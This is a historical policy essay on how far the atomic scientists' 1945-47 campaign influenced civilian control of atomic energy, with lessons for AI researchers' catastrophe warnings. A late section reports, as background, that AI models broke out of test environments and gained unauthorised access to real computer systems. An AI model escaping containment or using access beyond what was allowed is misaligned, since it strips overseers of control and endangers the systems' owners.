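# What the atomic scientists' advocacy achieved and its lessons for AI researchers' warnings

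## Who the atomic scientists were and how influence can be judged

The atomic scientists' movement was the organised political activity of former Manhattan Project scientists and their allies. The Manhattan Project was the secret, US-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The movement formed after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and it was strongest from then until 1947. Its members wanted a civilian agency, not the armed forces, to run atomic energy in the United States. They also wanted an international body to control its dangerous uses, so that no nation could arm in secret. Congress created a civilian agency in 1946, but no international body took control, and an arms race followed. AI researchers are now warning of catastrophe from a technology they helped to build, so it matters again how much the atomic scientists influenced the agency's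 creation and whether they could have done anything about the arms race.

### Dissent before Hiroshima

The worry about an arms race predates the movement. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in person to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb while an agreement was still possible. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Roosevelt showed some interest, but Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

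A year later the dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had designed the reactors that made plutonium. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, told his staff, and some of them set up a committee to study the question. Its chairman, James Franck, was a German refugee who had worked on his country's poison gas in the First World War. The seven-member committee finished its report on 11 June.

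In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any authority on national policy, but they argued carefully that an early, unannounced attack on Japan looked like a mistake whether or not international control of the bomb was possible. If control was possible, a surprise attack would lose the United States the trust that an agreement needed, because few governments would believe an offer to give up the bomb from a country that had secretly built it and suddenly used it. If control was not possible, an arms race was coming anyway and would start with the first use of the bomb, so the United States would do better to delay that use and lengthen its lead. Franck and colleagues preferred a demonstration on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. They left room for using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American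 public approved. They also admitted that delay might do more harm than good if the public would not support further work without a demonstration.

Stimson's committee asked its four scientific advisers, Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, the narrower question of whether any demonstration could end the war. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied on 16 June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel objects that the question left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which was Franck's main point. His criticism of the question is fair, but it is a little hard on the advisers' answer, since they also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before its use.

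Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee and the inventor of the nuclear chain reaction, then tried to reach the President directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities. In a letter of 4 July, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) described the appeal as resting on "purely moral considerations", though the version of 17 July also includes the practical argument that a country that set the precedent of using the new weapons would find it harder to bring them under control later.

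The signers of Szilard's petition ranged from a technician and several junior chemists to the physicist Eugene Wigner, and their unease was common in Chicago. When Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's new director, polled 150 of its scientists that July, 83 per cent chose one of the options that involved a demonstration. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. Two lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date each left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its signers' job titles, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

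### From laboratory groups to the Federation

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and they organised by workplace. The Association of Los Alamos Scientists formed on 30 August 1945. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago followed on 26 September, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*. Other groups formed in New York and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. They kept fairly quiet for nearly two months at the War Department's request. On 3 October the department's own atomic energy bill reached Congress, and many of the scientists read it as a plan for military control. People from every major project laboratory were in Washington by 31 October to found a national body, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate thesis on the movement (Drueding, 2004). This was the Federation of Atomic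 Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists early in 1946.

The size of the movement depends on who is counted. A report of 8 November in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Atomic Power* (1945) said the Federation had the support of more than 90 per cent of 1,300 scientific workers on the bomb. That figure may well have come from the Federation, but it fits the "about a thousand" organisers in the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*. Briggle, in *Federation of American Scientists*, puts the wider movement at roughly 3,000 and calls it a minority of American scientists. Nearly all the Manhattan Project's scientists thus supported the movement, but most American scientists took no part in it.

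They were also young. Drueding finds that only six of the 23 delegates at the Federation's Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. Most were working researchers with no political experience and no standing in government. William Higinbotham, a Los Alamos physicist in his mid-thirties, led the group that went round Capitol Hill teaching members of Congress and their staffs about the atom. *Newsweek* called them the "reluctant lobby". The movement also included famous scientists, among them Szilard, the Nobel laureate Harold Urey and, from 1946, Albert Einstein, who chaired a committee that raised money for it.

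Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence, Compton and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of wartime science, already had the government's ear and mostly stayed out of the movement. Lawrence discouraged scientists from joining organisations with non-scientific aims. Compton held that scientists who spoke on politics should make clear that they spoke as citizens, and he complained to his brother that "our scientific boys" had confused matters in Congress. Rank-and-file scientists had learned different degrees of trust during the war. In Chicago and Oak Ridge, strict security rules had kept groups from sharing what they knew. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that cleared scientists be allowed to talk freely to one another, and his staff were more willing to listen when he asked for patience.

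The separation was never complete. Compton had let Franck's committee do its work, and both he and Oppenheimer later wrote for the movement's book, *One World or None*. Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote the standard history of the movement, saw Oppenheimer as a helpful elder statesman to the younger scientists. Drueding, who takes much of her evidence from Smith, thinks this is too kind because Oppenheimer, though he often shared the movement's goals, disliked its methods and kept calling Los Alamos to calm the critics. On the evidence she gives, he was an occasional ally but not really a member.

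### The message and the demands

The movement argued that the bomb could not be kept secret for long, that there was no defence against it, and that the world therefore needed international control.

In October 1945, Time's *Heads Up* quoted a statement on secrecy by the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. They wrote that the greatest secret had been that a bomb could be built at all, and that a trained staff could now follow the War Department's published account step by step. The next month, 515 scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made their case on defence, which The Harvard Crimson reported in *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945). Ivan Getting, a division head at MIT's radar laboratory, put the chance of an adequate defence against atomic missiles at practically zero. Louis Ridenour, an expert on guided missiles, worried more about a bomb hidden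 by an enemy in peacetime in something like a grand piano. He thought the spying needed to find such bombs would make ordinary life almost unbearable.

A government could accept those two premises and still reject international control, relying instead on having more bombs than anyone else and on the threat of retaliation. Franck and colleagues had recognised this in June, and answered that a country which felt outnumbered would be tempted to strike first, and that an attacker could plant bombs in American cities beforehand. They may have been right, but this was a judgement about how governments behave when they are afraid. The scientists' knowledge of nuclear physics supported their claims about the secret much better than it supported this judgement, and an official could accept everything they said about the bomb and still reject their politics.

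The wartime appeals, the aims that the Federation of American Scientists lists in *Our History* and the early agenda that Briggle describes come to six demands:

1. No surprise use of the bomb on Japan. This came from the Chicago dissenters, before the movement existed.
2. Civilian control of atomic energy in the United States.
3. International control, soon enough to prevent an arms race. Franck and colleagues had already insisted on working controls, because no country could stake its existence on another's signature.
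4. An end to wartime secrecy in basic research, and freedom for scientists to publish and talk to one another.
5. Public education about atomic energy and its dangers.
6. The development of atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

The fifth depended largely on the scientists themselves. Each of the others needed a government to act, and international control needed several, including the Soviet Union's.

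### Four levels of influence and the counterfactual test

Scientists have influence when something turns out differently because of what they did. This can happen at four levels. *Attention* means that the press, the public or officials notice the warning. *Agenda* means that officials take up the scientists' question, or an option they proposed, as something to decide. *Decision* means that a law, an order or a treaty turns out differently. *Result* means that the world itself turns out differently, with fewer weapons, for example, or a war avoided. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Von Hippel writes that members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet the young atomic scientists in 1945, which is good evidence of attention but very weak evidence about how anyone voted.

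Judging influence at every level means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the scientists' advocacy. This counterfactual can only be estimated from the order of events, what officials already wanted, and similar cases where scientists kept quiet or went unheard.

The joint declaration that Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued on 15 November 1945 shows why the test is needed. It concerned international action to prevent "the use of atomic energy for destructive purposes" (Truman Library, 1945), and it endorsed the main aim of the Federation, which was then about two weeks old. Although Truman had already proposed such talks in a message to Congress on 3 October (Truman Library, 1945), four weeks before the scientists met to found the Federation, a campaigner could easily have claimed the credit. Stimson had recommended an approach to Russia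 even earlier, on 11 September, and later that month the acting Secretary of War, Patterson, told Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that he thoroughly agreed.

So the declaration would probably have come without the Federation. It is less clear that it would have come without any scientists. Truman told Congress that scientific opinion was "practically unanimous" that the essential theory was already widely known. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, Conant and his fellow administrator Vannevar Bush had been urging Stimson since September 1944 to release selected information about the project. The result of the test depends on which people one imagines absent, and in this case the advisers who worked in private have a better claim to influence than the campaigners.

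The same caution applies to the Federation's own record. In its history, the Federation of American Scientists calls itself instrumental in the passage of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up the civilian agency. Briggle also counts the agency as a major success for the cause, but finds the Federation's part in creating it hard to assess.

### The proposed conditions, and the AI researchers

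The Chicago scientists got nowhere in June 1945, and by November politicians were seeking them out. The thesis *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists* offers an explanation: during the war they had no formal channel to the people who decided, and afterwards they pooled their strength in national organisations. That is plausible, but a good deal else had changed in those five months. The war had ended, the bomb was public knowledge, and Congress had a bill in front of it. Organisation is one possible condition for influence among several, and eight are worth testing:

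- Timing: the scientists speak while a decision is still open and officials want advice on it.
- Moral authority: people listen because they believe the scientists act from conscience and not for gain.
- Accurate prediction: the scientists' forecasts come true, and early enough to count in their favour.
- Technical authority: decision-makers accept the scientists' expertise, and the dispute turns on something that expertise can settle.
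- Freedom to speak: scientists can tell what they know without losing their work, their security clearance or their liberty.
- Unity: the leading experts agree in public on the danger and on what to do about it.
- Access with independence: scientists can reach the people who decide, and can still contradict them.
- Lasting organisation: a body with members, money and staff keeps going after the first alarm has faded.

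The AI researchers in the comparison are those who have publicly warned of catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Current and former employees of these frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have also issued warnings. Other eminent researchers disagree, most prominently Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio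 and considers such fears greatly exaggerated. The nuclear comparison predates most of these warnings. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, for lessons on governing technologies such as AI.

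## Timing and the fight for civilian control

Good timing, the first proposed condition for influence, requires a decision that is still open, a shock that has drawn attention to the subject, and officials who have not yet settled on an answer. Franck and his colleagues lacked the last two in June 1945. By October the bomb was famous, and Congress had to decide who would run the plants and laboratories that the army had built in secret. Its members had no precedent to follow and no party line on atomic energy, and few of them understood it. They argued over two bills for ten months. The resulting law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, is the movement's best claim to have changed a decision.

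### The War Department's bill

Work on the first bill began well before the war ended. Bush and Conant's proposal reached Stimson in September 1944, and in the summer of 1945 two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, turned it into a draft. They wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible, and their draft gave the armed forces four of the nine seats on the governing commission. After the Interim Committee revised the draft, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly.

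The May–Johnson bill, as Drueding describes it, would have set up a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. It neither required nor forbade military officers in those two jobs. Scientists in Chicago took the wording to mean that an army man would be administrator, a navy man would be deputy, and the commissioners would be too busy elsewhere to overrule them. The commission would have taken custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and had full power over research involving nuclear fission on any scale. It could have declared any information secret. Breaking its security rules would have carried up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and a leak intended to harm the United States up to thirty years and $300,000.

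Drueding finds that the bill's omissions alarmed the scientists even more than these powers. It made no allowance for a future international agreement and had very little on peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought a foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

May's committee made matters worse by holding only one day of hearings, on 9 October. It heard from Patterson, by then Secretary of War; General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project; and Bush and Conant. All four supported the bill. Szilard brought copies of it to Chicago at about the same time, and the scientists there met that evening to discuss it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, wrote to Higinbotham that he had lost confidence in the project's scientific leaders and believed those leaders had been duped.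 On 11 October three of them, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, signed a telegram endorsing the bill, but Compton did not.

By 15 October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel. Szilard, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon objected to the hearing being limited to one day, and May agreed to a second day on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill, and Compton criticised its security rules. Oppenheimer still wanted the bill passed, with an amendment to protect research, though that week he also told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill". TIME's *The Guilty Men* described a House committee flooded with scientists' protests, and reported that some protesters talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

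The committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the penalties in the week of 22 October, but the protests continued. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the scientists' side was taken up by the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large trade union federation. In early November the Truman administration began to withdraw its support for the bill. By December so many senators opposed it that its backers did not bring it up for discussion.

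### McMahon's bill and the Canadian spies

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, had meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. Condon advised the committee, and scientists were its main witnesses when hearings opened on 27 November. On 20 December McMahon introduced a bill that answered nearly all of the movement's objections. It proposed a full-time civilian commission that would answer to the President, own all fissionable material and report every quarter. Any later international agreement would override the law.

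The bill did well at first. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, complained in January that the bill gave the armed forces no formal link to the commission, but a letter from Truman backing civilian control made front pages on 31 January. On 14 February even Patterson testified in favour, though without much enthusiasm.

Two days later the news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information, some of it about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. The case rested on Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk who had defected the previous September. The spying therefore predated the May–Johnson bill, but Congress and the public learned of it only in February. Letters to Congress supporting McMahon's bill dwindled almost overnight. Groves publicly blamed leaks on "loose talk among irresponsible scientists", and he told a closed session of McMahon's committee that the British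 physicist Alan Nunn May had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project. Other strains in relations with the Soviet Union also worked against McMahon's bill, including Stalin's refusal to withdraw troops from Iran on schedule.

On 12 March Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a military board that could look into any matter before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington, won over Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's Chief of Staff, and worked with Vandenberg on a new version that limited the board to military applications. The committee accepted it on 2 April. Forrestal had asked for something similar before the spy news, so the scientists would probably have had to accept a military board even without that news.

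The spy case had a clearer effect on the rules on secrecy. McMahon's original bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which treated atomic information as open until the commission restricted it. In April this became "Control of Information", which reversed the presumption and doubled the penalties. The new section also created the category of "restricted data" for information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons. Such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government, until the commission releases it. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, defended the looser rules, arguing that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, whereas open research could keep the country ahead in science. The Federation's leaders decided to ignore their own objections and push the bill through as fast as they could.

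The Senate passed the McMahon bill by voice vote on 1 June. In the House, J. Parnell Thomas tried to stall it with talk of subversive activity at Oak Ridge, foreshadowing the later loyalty investigations. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments, and the scientists then lobbied the members of the joint committee that had to reconcile the two versions. The committee kept the armed forces off the commission but retained the death penalty for deliberate leaks and wide powers for the FBI. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and the AEC took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

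### What the scientists won

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | Part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Role of the armed forces | Officers eligible for the two full-time posts | No formal liaison | Military Liaison Committee |
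| Atomic information | Secret whenever the commission chose | Open unless restricted | Weapons information secret unless released |
| Heaviest penalty for leaks | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |

The scientists ended up with a law that was in some ways harsher on secrecy than the May–Johnson bill they had set out to defeat. Their gain was in who would be in charge, though the May–Johnson bill also provided for a civilian commission. McMahon presented the choice as one between military and civilian control, which was good politics but exaggerated the difference. Even Drueding, who sympathises with the movement, concedes that the May–Johnson bill was not an open attempt by the military to take power.

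Groves's reaction suggests that the difference between the bills was real, although the objection is right about the wording. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he opposed McMahon's version because it gave the armed forces too small a place, made the commissioners full-time and put the weapons themselves in civilian custody. He had supported the May–Johnson bill, and he was in a good position to know which bill would leave the army with more control.

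Some of the scientists doubted that they had won even this. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had just been lobbying in Washington, called the final bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He thought it gave only the appearance of civilian control. The commission had to share all its information with the military board, which did not have to share its own, and the armed forces could go on making weapons with the President's approval. Furry added that much would depend on whom the President appointed, a point that defenders of the May–Johnson bill could also have made about their own commission.

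The programme also stayed centred on weapons. The Act's stated aims included improving public welfare and promoting world peace, but these were "subject at all times to the paramount objective" of defence. It made no provision for private nuclear power until Congress rewrote it in 1954. Its secrecy rules even cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the Manhattan Project on the understanding that the countries would share nuclear technology after the war. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the wartime agreement. This was a bad result for a movement that cared most about international control and whose hopes in the summer of 1946 rested on the Baruch Plan.

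### Rival explanations

The order of events suggests that the scientists influenced the outcome. On 9 October the May–Johnson bill had the support of the President, the War Department and a House chairman who wanted to pass it quickly. Then the scientists protested, May reopened the hearings, his committee amended the bill, and Truman dropped it. The National WWII Museum quotes a legal scholar who in 1948 called the scientists "a major political factor" in the legislation. That seems right, but several other people wanted a different bill for their own reasons.

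Vandenberg was one of them. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* credits organised scientific opposition with slowing the bill, but adds that Vandenberg held it up in the Senate through a parliamentary manoeuvre. He was trying to set up a joint committee on atomic energy, which a senator could easily want without caring about the penalties for physicists. McMahon also had something to gain. As a new senator, he would not normally have run a committee on the most talked-about subject in the country, but he got the job by proposing the committee himself. He would probably have wanted his own bill whatever the scientists did.

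Truman's change of mind is harder to explain. The museum attributes it to the testimony, the public outcry and an analysis by John Snyder, who ran the government's office for converting the economy to peacetime. Snyder objected that the bill neglected peaceful research and advised that a good bill should rest on scientific expertise, which sounds much like the movement's case. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists had also complained that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the President on policy, but a president would have good reason to object to that himself, and Truman's staff could have noticed it without the physicists' help.

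Government lawyers were important to both bills. Royall and Marbury shaped the first, and a young assistant to the counsel of McMahon's committee drafted the second. Drueding sees clear signs of the Chicago scientists' involvement in that draft, perhaps the best evidence of their influence. Vandenberg's manoeuvre and McMahon's ambition can explain why the first bill stalled, but not why its replacement had full-time civilian commissioners, open research and room for an international agreement. Without the scientists, Congress would probably have passed an amended May–Johnson bill after some delay.

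The delay that the scientists won in the autumn also hurt them. It pushed the decision into the spring, and by then the Canadian spy case had made much of what they wanted on secrecy impossible. They could hardly have avoided this, because they had no bill of their own to support until 20 December. The timing had favored them for only about four months, from the introduction of the May–Johnson bill to the news of the spy case.

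### Coxon's resignation and the Senate's AI bill

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

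In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon argued the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

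Two serving Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown across the industry. Coxon told ABC News (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026) that he had not expected much of a response and saw its size as a sign of "the moment being ripe".

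Congress seemed to move at once. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, the majority leader John Thune and the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz. People with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to the same report, as cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse).

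If so, one researcher did in two days what took the Federation months. However, the bill built on similar legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to aides cited in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Other lawmakers were responding more to the summer's incidents than to the resignation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill to test advanced AI and pointed to AI agents that had hacked into public systems. Most likely, Coxon moved an existing proposal up the agenda when the incidents had already made senators nervous.

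The Senate negotiators had not released a text by 15 September, so the bill's contents are known only from people close to the talks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. Another provision would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

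That last provision divided people who wanted regulation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined more than a dozen other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They cited the incidents and the whistleblowers, and asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

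By then the bill was in trouble. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, said the companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax". On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November midterm elections had essentially gone. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said any committee work on the bill would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress. Cantwell soon released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

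The shock helped Coxon, as did a Congress in which neither party had settled on a plan, but officials were not obliged to make a decision. In 1945 the government itself wanted a law, so the dispute was over which one to pass. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged quick passage because they thought nuclear research could not properly resume without a law. In 2026 the companies could carry on under existing rules, so opponents of regulation only had to wait for the recess.

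The atomic scientists also began with the easier task of stopping a bill. When they later wanted a bill passed, the President publicly supported it within six weeks of its introduction. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and supporters of an AI law would then need either the signature of a president who has suggested he would not sign or enough votes in both houses to override his veto.

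Three months is too short to judge the result. Three months after Hiroshima, the atomic scientists had a stalled bill and no replacement for it, and the Act was still nearly nine months away. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm results could still lead to a federal standard for AI.

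## Moral authority and public fear

While the Federation's leaders were lobbying for the McMahon bill, the atomic scientists were also trying to persuade the public that the world needed international control. Their great advantage was moral authority, because many people believed they were speaking from conscience. Moral authority is different from expertise and fame. Oppenheimer and Fermi knew at least as much about the bomb as the Federation's members did, and they endorsed the May–Johnson bill. Einstein was more famous than any of them and had not worked on the bomb. Moral authority is also easier to lose. A physicist who takes a well-paid job with a weapons contractor still knows his physics, but people would be right to be more skeptical when he next talks about weapons.

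### Why people listened in 1945

The scientists' strongest claim to public attention was that they had made the weapon. In a passage quoted by Time, London's *News Chronicle* wrote that they did not disclaim responsibility for atomic energy but "insist upon taking it". People could also see what the bomb did. The historian Boyer writes in *Fallout* (1998), his collected essays on American nuclear culture, that newspapers and radio compared Hiroshima with American cities of the same size, although the government dismissed the early reports of radiation sickness as Japanese propaganda.

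The scientists also seemed to be arguing against their own interest. Truman had called the bomb "the greatest achievement of organized science in history", and the press eagerly reported what even the project's graduate students said. Physicists could have enjoyed this acclaim and kept quiet. They did have some self-interest, because the secrecy rules they were fighting in Congress threatened their careers and their right to publish. But few people can have thought that this was why they were predicting the end of civilisation.

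The scientists' moral objections carried less weight with the public on the bombing itself. Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities, and some weeks later that 69 per cent thought its development a good thing, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2020). George Gallup's explanation, which the Gallup organization reprints, was that people credited the bomb with hastening the end of the war and expected useful atomic energy to follow. Graham argues in *The Politics of Failure* (1989), a dissertation on opinion polls and arms control, that many leading advocates of international control lost credibility with the public because they had opposed the bombing. This is plausible, but Graham infers it from polls about the bomb, not about the scientists.

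Truman had no patience with remorse. When Oppenheimer told him shortly after the war that scientists felt they had blood on their hands, Truman ridiculed him. In one version of the story, he offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe it off.

### The campaign

In January 1946 Harold Urey published "I'm a Frightened Man" in *Collier's*, a mass-circulation magazine. "I write this to frighten you," he began, adding that all the scientists he knew were frightened too. Higinbotham told readers of the *New York Times Magazine* that once war was declared, they, their homes or their businesses might disappear in the next second. A Chicago radio station broadcast an account of an atomic attack on the city in which troops closed off the ruins and nobody tried to identify the dead. Scientists' groups often helped write such programmes.

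The scientists deliberately frightened the public. Boyer quotes a Manhattan Project veteran who said in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" would rally the public. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one of the group's speakers to "scare them a little" and give them some science along the way. The speeches and articles almost always ended with an appeal for international control, which the scientists sincerely thought was the only solution.

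*One World or None*, the movement's book, appeared in the spring of 1946 and sold 100,000 copies. Bohr, Einstein and Oppenheimer contributed, and Ridenour, who had worried about a bomb in a grand piano, wrote a chapter called "There Is No Defense". A nine-minute film with the same title as the book followed later that year. It compared how many people one weapon could kill, from a Roman soldier's lance (one) to the Hiroshima bomb (more than 100,000), and then presented a choice between destruction and United Nations control of atomic weapons.

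Much of the money came from the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein and Szilard founded in May 1946, with Einstein as chairman and Urey as his deputy. The committee hoped to raise $1 million for public education. It passed donations on to the Federation, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and similar bodies, and several of its members went on lecture tours. It also published six "facts" that it said all scientists accepted. One was that no military defence against atomic bombs was to be expected. Another, that only international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war could solve the problem, was a political judgement rather than a fact of physics. Boyer later found that his father, a largely apolitical businessman, had kept one of the committee's pamphlets and underlined passages in it.

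Some sympathisers disliked the scientists' appeals to fear. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what nations could gain by cooperating. The historian and critic Lewis Mumford thought people would stop listening as the warnings grew louder. In the summer of 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that Americans had been living on horror stories for two years, and called fear "an unreliable ally". His agency was promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy, which gave him his own reason to object.

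### What the polls found

The most detailed evidence on how the public reacted comes from a study that the Social Science Research Council proposed early in 1946 and two foundations funded through Cornell University. Interviewers questioned people that June and August, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports the full results. Eberhart (1947), a member of the team, summarised the longer interviews for the *Bulletin*.

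Eberhart reported that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. Yet when interviewers asked people how worried they were about it, half said not at all and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason that implied there was no danger, such as that America alone had the bomb. Most said that they could do nothing about it, that they were busy, or that it was somebody else's job. One of them knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities but was content to "let the government worry about it".

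Other pollsters asked about the secret and about international control. The table paraphrases the questions. The figure for the country's most important problem comes from Jackson (1946), in *The Quarter's Polls*, the figures on worry come from Eberhart, and the rest come from Graham's collection.

| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Should the new UN Security Council control the secret of making atomic bombs, or should the US and England keep it? | Keep it 73%, Security Council 19% |
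| October 1945 | The same | Keep it 64%, Security Council 24% |
| October 1945 | What is the most important problem facing the country in the next year? | Jobs 42%, strikes 32%, controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
| February 1946 | Can the US keep the secret permanently, or will other countries find out for themselves? | Others will find out 85% |
| March 1946 | Should the world organisation pass and enforce a law so that no country can make atomic bombs? | Should 72% |
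| July 1946 | Should there eventually be some sort of international control, or should each country be free to make its own bombs? | International control 58% |
| August 1946 | How worried are you about the atomic bomb? | Not at all, about half; worried, about a quarter |
| October 1946 | Should the Security Council control the secret, or should the US and England keep it? | Keep it 75%, Security Council 18% |
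| October 1947 | Would you favour international control if it meant UN inspections in every country? | Favour 79%, oppose 14% |
| October 1947 | If it meant that the US had to stop making bombs? | Favour 59%, oppose 31% |
| October 1947 | If it meant giving the international agency all the information it needed? | Favour 41%, oppose 48% |
| October 1947 | If it meant that the US had to destroy all its bombs? | Favour 40%, oppose 52% |

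People thus accepted one of the movement's main arguments, that the secret would not last, but rejected the scientists' conclusion and wanted to keep it anyway. They favored inspection, and international control in general, but opposed handing over information. Eberhart found that most of those who opposed giving the UN control over the bomb thought this meant giving the secret to foreign countries. A third of the public could not say, even vaguely, what the United Nations was for.

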